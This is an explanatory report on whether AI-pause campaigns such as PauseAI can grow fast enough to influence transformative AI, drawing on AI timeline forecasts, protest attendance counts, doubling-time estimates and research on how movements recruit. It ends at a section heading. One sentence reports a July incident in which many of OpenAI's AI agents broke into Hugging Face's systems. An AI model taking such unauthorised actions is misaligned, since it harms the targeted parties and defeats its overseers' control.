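# Can advocacy movements grow fast enough to influence transformative AI within a decade?

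## What would a movement have to achieve, and how much time might it have?

Since 2023, volunteers in several countries have campaigned for governments to restrict or halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their best-known demand is a pause in training more capable frontier AI, and most of them want to achieve this through an international agreement. They argue that AI companies do not know how to keep much more capable systems under control. Some forecasters expect transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years or much sooner. Movements have often needed more than ten years to change the law.

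Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated capability. Because most timelines forecast abilities rather than effects on society, they don't directly predict when AI will become transformative. A system could outperform most office workers for some years before firms and public services reorganised around it.

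### What a movement is for

A movement is many people and groups acting together over time, largely outside institutions, for a shared public aim. Favourable public opinion is weaker, because a voter can tell a pollster that AI worries her and never write a letter, attend a meeting or change her vote over it. Campaigners want to turn such people into a constituency, meaning organised supporters whom politicians can see and count, and whom they expect to vote with the issue in mind.

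Da Rui and Fournes make the full case for building a movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They write for PauseAI, an international campaign group, and describe a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group's position there but asked for more public support. Her request illustrates how public support could help politicians act, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one conversation, reported by people who were raising money to build that support. They also cite Charles Tilly, a researcher on social movements, who listed worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment as what makes political leaders take notice, but an opinion poll can show only numbers.

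A movement is also larger than any organisation in it. PauseAI reports thousands of supporters and volunteers and an organised presence in more than 15 countries, on about $600,000 since 2023. A movement could continue if PauseAI closed, and PauseAI could prosper even if nobody outside it took up the cause.

Other groups practise insider advocacy, which seeks change through briefings, drafting and jobs in government or companies rather than mass participation. Insiders can start without years of recruitment. But da Rui and Fournes think their work stalls without a constituency, because even a legislator who believes most of an excellent briefing goes back to the subjects her voters write to her about.

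The same campaigners name five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate visible enough to reward the leaders who sign
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework ready for use
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into a political decision

They think PauseAI can help with the mandate, the political will and the readiness for sudden events, and they leave expert agreement and most of the drafting to others. A national rule, such as a duty to let outside testers examine a system, would need less because one legislature can pass it. The time a movement needs therefore depends heavily on what it demands, and a pause under an international treaty is among the slowest demands to achieve.

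### How far the forecasts differ

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The group has often forecast the arrival of what it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030, meaning that each thought the milestone as likely as not to arrive by then. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

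In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and its forecast dates moved slightly closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

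Their main new evidence was an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check that share properly because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

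The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares AI Futures' alarm but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts of this kind rest on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites internal OpenAI and Google data on real work, where AI systems manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and he says the gap has been widening.

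Broader panels give much later dates than company leaders do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that used a demanding definition and included both AI experts and forecasters with strong records. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

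| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Authors had not settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050; 25% chance by 2039 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (the median expert gives this 80%) |
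| Tom's Guide, on Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, described as human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |

These forecasts are for different milestones. An automated coder writes software, while AGI, as the experts define it, must outperform strong professionals in law, accounting and every other desk occupation, at a limited price. The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from differences in what the forecasters were asked.

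None of the rows gives a date for transformative AI itself. The closest evidence is another question in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, on how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact on the scale of electricity, 24% to one on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. Added together, these give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if the term means an impact at least as large as electricity's, or 35% if it means one at least as large as agriculture's.

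Forecasts also shift back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes forecasters moving their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away during 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to discount his dates a little. A campaign planned entirely around any one of these dates would be relying on a forecast that may well change again within a year.

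### The time budget

Before a demand binds anyone, a movement must grow to a size that politicians notice and get its issue onto the political agenda, so that a government or legislature is actually considering a decision. Lawmakers must then enact a rule. Finally, officials must bring it into force, which usually means hiring staff, writing standards and setting penalties. Let *G*, *A*, *E* and *F* stand for the years that growth, agenda, enactment and entry into force take, and *T* for the years until the AI in question arrives. The rule is in time if

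*G* + *A* + *E* + *F* ≤ *T*

Campaigners have most influence over growth and the agenda, so it helps to put those alone on one side:

*G* + *A* ≤ *T* − (*E* + *F*)

Suppose transformative AI arrives in seven years, and enacting a rule and bringing it into force takes three. A movement then has four years to grow and get a decision in front of lawmakers. If growth takes three years, only one is left for getting onto the agenda. Waiting a year to start would use up a quarter of those four years, though only a seventh of the time until AI arrives.

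If law takes the same three years, the time left for growth and the agenda depends heavily on which date in the table is used. Counting from November 2026, Lifland's April median of mid-2030 leaves about six months for both together. With Kokotajlo's mid-2028, the law alone would take longer than the time available. The experts' 2050 leaves about twenty years.

The sum is stricter than real politics in one respect, because the steps can overlap. Supporters can keep joining while a committee debates, and insiders can draft a rule years before anyone is ready to vote on it, which shortens *E* when the chance comes. The sum also oversimplifies *T*, which is a range of dates with probabilities attached. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. On those figures, a movement that needs seven years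 in all would have a 20% to 40% chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives. Halstead's dates have since moved earlier in the November revision, so he would presumably now give such a movement worse odds. On the experts' figures, the chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20% (a quarter of 80%), so the seven-year movement would very probably finish in time.

How much time a movement has depends partly on what it achieves. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have described what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates are the deadline for a movement that has not yet slowed AI development. A partial success, such as a rule that delayed the largest training runs, would give the movement more time to win its next demand.

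### Why the deadline may come before the AI

A movement has until the last date on which a rule could still work, which may be well before transformative AI arrives. Zvi distinguishes between the time until a given capability exists, the time until a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AI is visibly in charge. He has loss of control to AI in mind, but ordinary politics could close off the choice sooner.

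One of these is money. In April AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached the range of $10 billion. Companies growing this fast can pay for a great deal of lobbying, and they become employers and investors whom governments hesitate to offend. da Rui and Fournes argue that binding the AI companies also becomes harder as their systems become part of public infrastructure. A ministry that runs its benefits office on a company's model has its own reason to oppose a rule that might interrupt the service.

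Positions can also become harder to change. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. A politician who has publicly rejected a slowdown must reverse his position to accept one later. How difficult that is remains uncertain, since politicians do change position when voters insist.

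A rule against training a system also has to take effect before the training starts. METR investigated three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen, so people outside the company may be judging the danger by older systems. Lifland and colleagues add that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A law that stopped the original company would then not be enough. If considerations like these make the last useful date two years earlier, the four years in the worked example become two.

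Advances in AI may also draw in supporters and so shorten the time a movement needs to grow. The November findings had some of this effect among specialists. AI Futures called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Zvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause. A movement can cite these calls, but a few prominent experts don't amount to a base of support.

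Evidence that AI progress shifts the views of the wider public is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Experts raised their average rating by 0.20 and strong forecasters by 0.39, but members of the public raised theirs by only 0.07. AI Futures had expected the issue to become more important to voters, and calls this its biggest predictive error because the survey it was tracking showed no increase. It suspects that the survey was a poor measure and that AI is much more prominent than a year ago. AI progress may bring in supporters, but it seems safer for a campaign not to count on this.

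### Urgent, or already too late?

Short timelines support two opposite conclusions about building a movement. One is that every month of delay matters, so campaigners should recruit now. The other is that a movement cannot mature in time, so the money would do more good in insider advocacy, which can show results within one legislative session.

da Rui and Fournes list the second view among the strongest objections to their work and answer that they have already built a meaningful share of the movement on very little money. That reply shows that an organisation can be cheap. It does not show that a movement can reach the necessary size in two years, or in four. Their better argument concerns preparation: a sudden event may open a brief chance for a decision, and only people who had organised beforehand could use it. This makes early work valuable even on a short timeline, provided that such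 an event comes and leaves time to act.

They also distinguish a focused constituency, large enough for particular legislators to notice, from a social movement with the power to reshape norms. They think the constituency could be built in time across a wide range of plausible timelines. The movement would need considerably more money, and presumably more years. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could consistently think that the constituency is worth funding and the larger movement is hopeless.

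The choice between the two conclusions also depends on how much weight a campaign gives to the risk of being wrong about the date. Zvi holds that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it bets on 2027 with no fallback in case the crucial events come later. By that standard, it would be a bad plan for a campaign to use up its volunteers and savings on one final push next year, or to wait until 2031 for its first serious contact with a legislature.

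## How large are the campaigns on frontier AI, and how fast are they growing?

The campaigns on frontier AI are small, but they have grown quickly from almost nothing. In 2023 two people attended the first protest by PauseAI UK, the British branch of PauseAI. Its marches now draw hundreds. The branch estimates that attendance has doubled about every seven months, and at that rate a million people would march in late 2032. But growth, the first term in the time budget, is very uncertain, because the estimate is based on a handful of protests and PauseAI UK shared the largest of them with a group with different aims.

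### The groups and their own figures

Nearly all the figures come from the campaigns themselves, and groups that need donations have a reason to overstate their numbers. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collects descriptions of the grassroots groups, most of them written by the groups, and warns that nobody has independently verified the claims.

PauseAI has the widest geographic spread: Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished Guardian report from October 2026, describes it as a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries. The reported total of thousands of supporters and volunteers does not separate people who help every week from people who once filled in a form. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, estimated in mid-2026 that about 20 of its volunteers each spent more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and that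 perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event or take part in an action when asked. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, so its supporters and money should not be counted in PauseAI's totals. Size figures are much harder to find for PauseAI US, for StopAI, which favours civil disobedience, and for ControlAI, which briefs politicians and runs publicity campaigns. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that an early poll by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov found 60% support in the UK for a global ban on AI smarter than humans, but the poll does not show how many active supporters ControlAI had.

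Stop the AI Race, based in San Francisco, is best known for its marches. Its leader is Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. The group asks the head of every major AI company to publicly promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same.

Pull the Plug, a British group that started in January 2026, has about 300 members, according to Formosa Deportiva. It campaigns only partly on frontier AI and also objects to surveillance, misinformation and the environmental harm from data centres. It matters to the count because the claim of rapid growth depends on the London march, which it helped organise.

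Petitions produce much bigger numbers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that on 3 October 2026 more than 60 online creators, with over 300 million subscribers between them, launched Team Human, a campaign demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. The Center, a non-profit, supports the campaign and plans to deliver the petition's signatures to legislators. Subscribers won't necessarily sign, and many people presumably subscribe to several of the channels. The petition would have about 300,000 signatures if one subscriber in a thousand signed, and about 3,000 if one in 100,000 did.

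### From two people to a few hundred

Miller says in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that only two campaigners, Miller and the organiser Alistair Stewart, attended the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places across six countries for 21 October 2023. By May 2024 PauseAI was claiming 14 cities in 12 countries, double the number of places seven months earlier. But ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) put the London turnout that May at 20 or so, about the same as in November 2023.

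The jump came on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups marched past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had taken part. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported an estimated 300 at the peak and, by Pull the Plug's count, 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. These two figures are compatible, because people come and go during the day. They conflict with Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which a volunteer who was on the march recalled "thousands of other people". Miller has called even the figure of 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd from any one spot on the route.

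San Francisco has a shorter record. Trazzi said that nearly 200 people joined his protest march in March 2026 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the crowd at his next march, on 11 July, at about 400. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Depending on which report is right, attendance either doubled in less than four months or barely grew.

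Protesters marched in London again on 21 November, from the BBC's offices to Downing Street. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) and *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (Yeni Şafak) both reported "hundreds" of marchers.

| Date | City | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| November 2023 | London | About 20 | A critic of PauseAI UK's growth claim |
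| May 2024 | London | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | London | "A few dozen", or about 75 | Transformer; the same critic |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | A News; Yeni Şafak |

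### The claim that attendance doubles every seven months

Miller's *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a progress report and appeal for funds, contains the claim about growth. He wrote that protest attendance had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, with a doubling time of about seven months. The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. If attendance starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

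*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Two London protests are enough to calculate the doubling time, *d*. About 20 people attended one in November 2023, and about 300 attended one in February 2026. That is a fifteenfold increase, or 3.9 doublings, in 27 months, so *d* is 6.9 months.

A commenter on the post objected to the figure of 300. Miller had said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented on the march, so only about 150 people had come to ask for a pause. Counting only such people, the commenter's series is roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150. Growth from 20 to 150 over the same 27 months is 2.9 doublings, or one about every 9.3 months. The commenter doubted that the figures showed exponential growth at all.

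Miller largely accepted this. He replied that he had not meant seven months as a precise figure, only to show that the protests were getting bigger and that their growth was speeding up. He did think 150 was somewhat too low, because PauseAI had collected more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both. Another attendee guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. If so, only 75 people came for a pause, and the doubling time would be about 14 months.

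The doubling time also depends on the starting date. London's turnout was the same in November 2023 and May 2024, so the trend could start in either month. Starting in May 2024 shortens every doubling time by more than a fifth. The critic's figures then double every 7.2 months, almost exactly the rate the critic disputed.

### How long a million marchers would take

In the post, Miller imagines a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations for a global pause. Nobody has shown that governments give way at a million marchers, but the figure is convenient for comparing the two estimates.

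Growing from 300 marchers to a million takes 11.7 doublings. At seven months each, that is 82 months, or 6.8 years, so a march of a million would take place in late 2032. Starting from the critic's figure of 150 takes 12.7 doublings. At 9.3 months each, that is 9.8 years, so the march would take place in late 2035. Most of the gap comes from the slower growth rate, since halving the starting crowd adds only one doubling. The table shows how the result changes with the starting point and with the estimate of how many people came to support a pause in February 2026.

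| Trend starts from | Marchers counted in February 2026 | Doubling time | A million marchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in November 2023 | 300 | 6.9 months | Late 2032 |
| 20 in November 2023 | 150 | 9.3 months | Late 2035 |
| 20 in November 2023 | 75 | 14.2 months | 2042 |
| 20 in May 2024 | 300 | 5.4 months | Mid-2031 |
| 20 in May 2024 | 150 | 7.2 months | Late 2033 |

All of these dates fall after the shortest AI timelines and before 2050, the median expert estimate for AGI. In the previous section's worked example, a movement had four years to grow and to get a decision in front of lawmakers. After four years of growth from February 2026, a London protest would draw about 35,000 people on Miller's trend, or about 5,400 on the critic's.

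Miller thinks it would take both steady doubling and a serious AI catastrophe, short of an existential one, to bring out the million marchers. In his scenario, the catastrophe frightens the public while the protests are already growing, and PauseAI UK immediately calls a march. The critic calculated that the trend alone would bring around 10,000 marchers by February 2029, a date based on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so the catastrophe would have to multiply the crowd by 100. The critic roughly estimated a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance that a big enough event occurs and a 10% chance that the government acts on the protest, which gives a combined chance of 0.5%.

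Miller thought the catastrophe more likely, at about 30%. He also pointed out that a government is far more likely to act after a catastrophe, so the last figure should be the chance that it acts given that one has happened. He considered that chance fairly high but didn't give a number. If it were 50%, the result would be 7.5%, fifteen times the critic's. They disagree mostly about how governments behave after a shock, and counts of past protests have very little bearing on that.

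### What the November march can test

For the London march, nine months after February's protest, Miller's trend predicts about 730 people and the critic's predicts about 290. The reported attendance of "hundreds" fits both, so it does not settle the dispute. It is also too vague to show whether Miller managed, as he had hoped, to hold a protest at least twice as large as February's by about the end of the year.

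Even an exact count for November would need careful interpretation. The two news reports name only PauseAI UK as the organiser of that march, whereas Pull the Plug brought a good part of February's crowd. If 300 people came in November, total attendance would show no growth since February, although the number marching for a pause might have doubled from 150.

The march's turnout is also hard to interpret because it followed a few months of unusual news. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A turnout of 730 would have matched the seven-month trend but not confirmed it, because one sudden burst of interest could have produced the same number. Miller told Foot that the campaign had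 grown fairly steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

Pull the Plug has announced its own London march for 5 December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic control of AI and does not mention a pause. A large crowd would be evidence of wider anger about AI but would not extend PauseAI's series.

### Why a few protests cannot establish an exponential

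An exponential curve has two adjustable numbers, the starting size and the doubling time, so it can fit any two protests of different sizes perfectly. Testing the curve requires data points beyond those two, and London has two or three, each with a large margin of error.

The result also depends almost entirely on the last data point, from February 2026. Without it, the series runs from 20 people in November 2023 to between 40 and 75 in the summer of 2025, a doubling time of between 10 and 19 months. The figures are equally consistent with protests staying small for about two years and then jumping when a second organisation joined in. If that is what happened, they give no reason to expect another doubling seven months later.

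Miller says that turnout is always strongly correlated with the work spent on organising. He explains that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy and did far less work on it. If he is right about the correlation, part of the growth since then reflects the branch gaining a deputy director and a team of volunteers, and that growth may continue only as long as the staff and the team keep growing.

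Even a real exponential would slow down in the end. New marchers come mainly from people who already worry about AI, have a free Saturday and are willing to be seen at a protest. As more of them join, fewer are left to recruit. The standard simple model of this is the logistic curve, in which growth depends on the share of the pool that remains:

growth per month = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of people already taking part, *K* is the number who could ever be persuaded to, and *r* is the growth rate when almost none of them have joined. Once half of them have joined, each participant recruits new people at half the original rate.

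Today's protests are too small to show how many people would ever march for a pause. Suppose that only 20,000 people within reach of London would. If attendance started at 300, with an initial doubling time of seven months, the march of November 2026 would have drawn about 716 people, compared with about 731 if the pool were unlimited. A head count of a moving march is too imprecise to detect that difference. After three years the difference would be obvious, at about 7,000 against 10,600, and the smaller pool could never supply a million marchers.

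The pool may expand. Miller pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI as following a bell curve, and he expects progress in AI to push more and more people past their threshold. Growth would accelerate at first, but once the typical person is worried, each further advance would convert fewer people than the one before. The Forecasting Research Institute found little change among the public, but it ran its survey before the events of the summer and did not ask people whether they would march.

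### Marchers, signatures and committed volunteers

The news of August and September 2026 affected some measures of the campaigns' size much more than others. Formosa Deportiva reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled from about 50 to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Foot reported in mid-September that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign in a matter of days, but did not say who had counted them. Both figures can be right if most people added only their names and a small minority offered to help. The London march two months later drew hundreds of people.

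The figures differ because signing, marching and volunteering take different amounts of time and effort. Signing takes a minute and can be done from anywhere. A march takes an afternoon and is easiest for people who live nearby. Volunteers have to come back repeatedly, often to do dull work. Even among people who sign up for a march, some don't attend. For a protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, the critic recalled more than 100 sign-ups and a turnout closer to 75.

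Weekly sign-up figures also don't subtract the people who leave. If 681 people join in one week and 650 of them later leave, the campaign has grown by only 31. Turnout figures have a similar weakness, since two marches of 300 could involve the same 300 people or 600 different ones. Signature counts don't show who signed, which may be part of a petition's value. PauseAI's British branch gathered just over 60 signatures for an open letter to Demis Hassabis in August 2025, all from UK politicians.

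Committed volunteers are probably the best guide to what a campaign can do next, because they organise the marches and recruit the people who attend. They are also the scarcest kind of supporter. Miller's other scenario for success needs 10,000 of them across the UK, or some 20 in each parliamentary constituency. Growing to that number from the 100 who reliably turned up in mid-2026 would take 6.6 doublings, or just under four years if volunteers doubled every seven months. Growing from the 20 who worked behind the scenes would take more than five years at the same rate. There is no record of volunteer numbers over time to show whether they double anywhere near that fast. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before transformative AI at about 20% with his present staff and funding, and at about 50% with ten staff. In these estimates he counted as a volunteer anyone who gives five hours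 a month, including time at protests.

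## What makes a movement grow quickly?

A movement grows when its members recruit people faster than members leave. Sociologists have studied who gets asked to join, how many others a person wants to see taking part before joining, and why some recruits stay. The protest counts can't show whether growth will continue, but this research suggests what it would depend on.

### Most recruits already know someone

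Researchers used to explain why people joined movements mainly by their psychology and motives. *Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) argued instead that someone is likely to join if she has a personal link to a member and no competing ties that pull her away. Two neighbours with the same opinions can therefore behave differently if only one has a friend in the movement. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) reports that researchers now widely accept that mobilisation spreads mainly through personal networks, although media coverage and organisations also contribute.

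Activists usually care more about their cause than other people do, so comparing the two groups makes it hard to tell what else leads people to join. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published a better comparison, using application forms from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. McAdam compared 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

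McAdam concluded that strong belief in a cause disposes people to act, while experience and supportive networks help them go through with it. We can't infer from his comparison that belief is unimportant among the general public, since everyone in it had cared enough to apply to spend the summer in Mississippi. He also limited his explanation to risky or demanding activism. An afternoon march in London takes much less commitment than a summer in Mississippi, so friends may have less influence on who turns up.

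Some relationships recruit better than others. In a 2008 study summarised in *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison annotated reading list on movements and networks, Chaeyoon Lim found little evidence that close ties recruit activists better than loose ones. Ties formed in civic associations worked best for recruiting protesters. A PauseAI volunteer might therefore have more success with people from her residents' association than with her best friend. Relationships can also discourage people from joining, and da Rui and Fournes give the example of colleagues who find the subject of AI risk embarrassing.

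Recruitment through personal ties can be very fast at first, because each new member brings new acquaintances. It slows once members mostly know each other. A campaign whose supporters all work in technology could reach that point while most of the country has never met a member. Persuading a whole organisation to join would add many new ties at once.

### How one person can decide the size of a crowd

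People also look at how many others are taking part when they decide whether to join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others are protesting.

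His best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, which makes two and brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start protesting, but nobody would join a crowd of one, and the protest would end with a single participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of how willing people were to protest would show two almost identical groups.

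The same reasoning works for any group. Let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people are taking part now, *F*(*n*) will take part next, and growth stops when

*F*(*n*) = *n*

In the first group *F*(1) is 2, so the crowd keeps growing. In the second *F*(1) is 1, and it stops there.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the second group, one extra person turning up on a whim would make a crowd of two. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, and everyone else would follow. Campaigners can try to recruit that extra person by ringing a few hesitant supporters or arranging for friends to travel together.

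Nobody measured the thresholds behind the London protests, so we can't tell whether Pull the Plug's supporters closed a gap in them by joining the march of February 2026. One can always invent a set of thresholds that fits the turnout afterwards. The same problem arises with much larger events such as the Arab Spring, for which models of this kind were among the most popular explanations, as Slee (2012) notes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. These models show that sudden growth is possible, but they are of little use for predicting when it will come.

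### Concern that people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions such as those of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprise almost everyone. He distinguished what people privately want from what they say in public. Under a repressive government, a person weighs the danger of speaking out against the discomfort of pretending to agree. The danger falls as more people speak out, because the police can't arrest everyone. A few open dissenters can therefore make it safe for slightly more cautious people to join them, and those people make it safe for others. Opposition seems to appear suddenly, although much of it already existed in private. Even the dissenters can't tell beforehand how close they are to success, because everyone else is still hiding their views.

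Da Rui and Fournes think something similar could happen with AI, because many people worry about it but say little, assuming their view is unpopular. The penalty for speaking out here is embarrassment or damage to a career. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares a politician who speaks out early to a fund manager who invests differently from everyone else. Clients forgive a manager for losing money when the whole market falls, but they leave if that manager is the only one who lost money. A visible movement would make worried politicians and professionals less alone in speaking out.

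An ordinary poll can't show how much concern people hide in this way. Most people in the early YouGov poll were willing to tell a pollster that they backed a ban on AI smarter than humans, but very few of them have ever campaigned for one. Fear of disapproval could explain the difference, but so could low salience, which means that an issue has little effect on how people vote or act. The distinction matters to a campaign because people who are hiding a strong view may speak up as soon as others do, while people who care more about their rent will probably stay at home however many others march.

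Pollsters could separate the two by asking people what they think, what they believe most others think, and whether they have ever raised the subject at work. If most people were worried but thought they were in a minority, that would support the idea of hidden concern. Publishing the result might help bring that concern into the open.

Pollsters can also use a list experiment, which lets people admit to a view without the pollster knowing which of them hold it. Suppose half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "AI could kill most people in my lifetime". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the added statement. If only 25% agree when asked directly, about 15% of the public are hiding that view. A real survey would need a large sample to detect such a gap. It would also reveal little about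 the views of members of parliament or company managers, who have more to lose by speaking out and are hard to poll in large numbers.

### Why news travels faster than commitment

People can learn news from a single contact, but they usually need encouragement from several people they trust before they make a demanding or controversial commitment. The sociologist Damon Centola calls this pattern complex contagion. For example, a woman who sees a post about a march is more likely to give up her Saturday for it if three people she trusts are going, because their decision makes attending seem sensible and she won't have to stand there alone.

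The best network for spreading a movement depends on how many of a person's contacts must join before that person does. Suppose that people join a campaign only after two of their contacts have joined. In a circle of five friends who all know each other, two members are enough to bring in the other three. One of the five also has a cousin who knows nobody else in the circle. He hears about the campaign the same evening but doesn't join, because only one of his contacts has. Loose ties between separate circles are excellent for spreading news, but they often aren't enough to get people to join.

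Centola tested this by placing people who joined an online health community in networks he had designed. Sign-ups to a health forum spread further and faster where people's contacts overlapped than where links were random. This is good evidence about the effect of network shape, because he controlled who was connected to whom. It is weaker evidence about protest, since registering for a forum involves very little effort or risk. His result is compatible with Lim's, because Centola studied how many contacts encourage a person and Lim studied how close those contacts are.

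Online campaigns are therefore likely to gain signatures much faster than volunteers. The creators behind Team Human can tell millions of people about their petition in a day, but many viewers will hear of it from one creator and know nobody else who has signed. An easy action like signing can also leave people feeling they have done their part. To gain volunteers, the campaign would have to introduce signers to each other, for example by inviting all those in one town to the same meeting.

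Repeated contact, which a single video can't provide, can happen online too. PauseAI began in 2023 on Discord, a chat platform, and held weekly group calls with its first members. Local groups provide this contact in person, and da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI France started ten of them in about six months. But building groups town by town is slower than publishing a video, which is a serious drawback if transformative AI is only a few years away.

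### Turning people out or training them to lead

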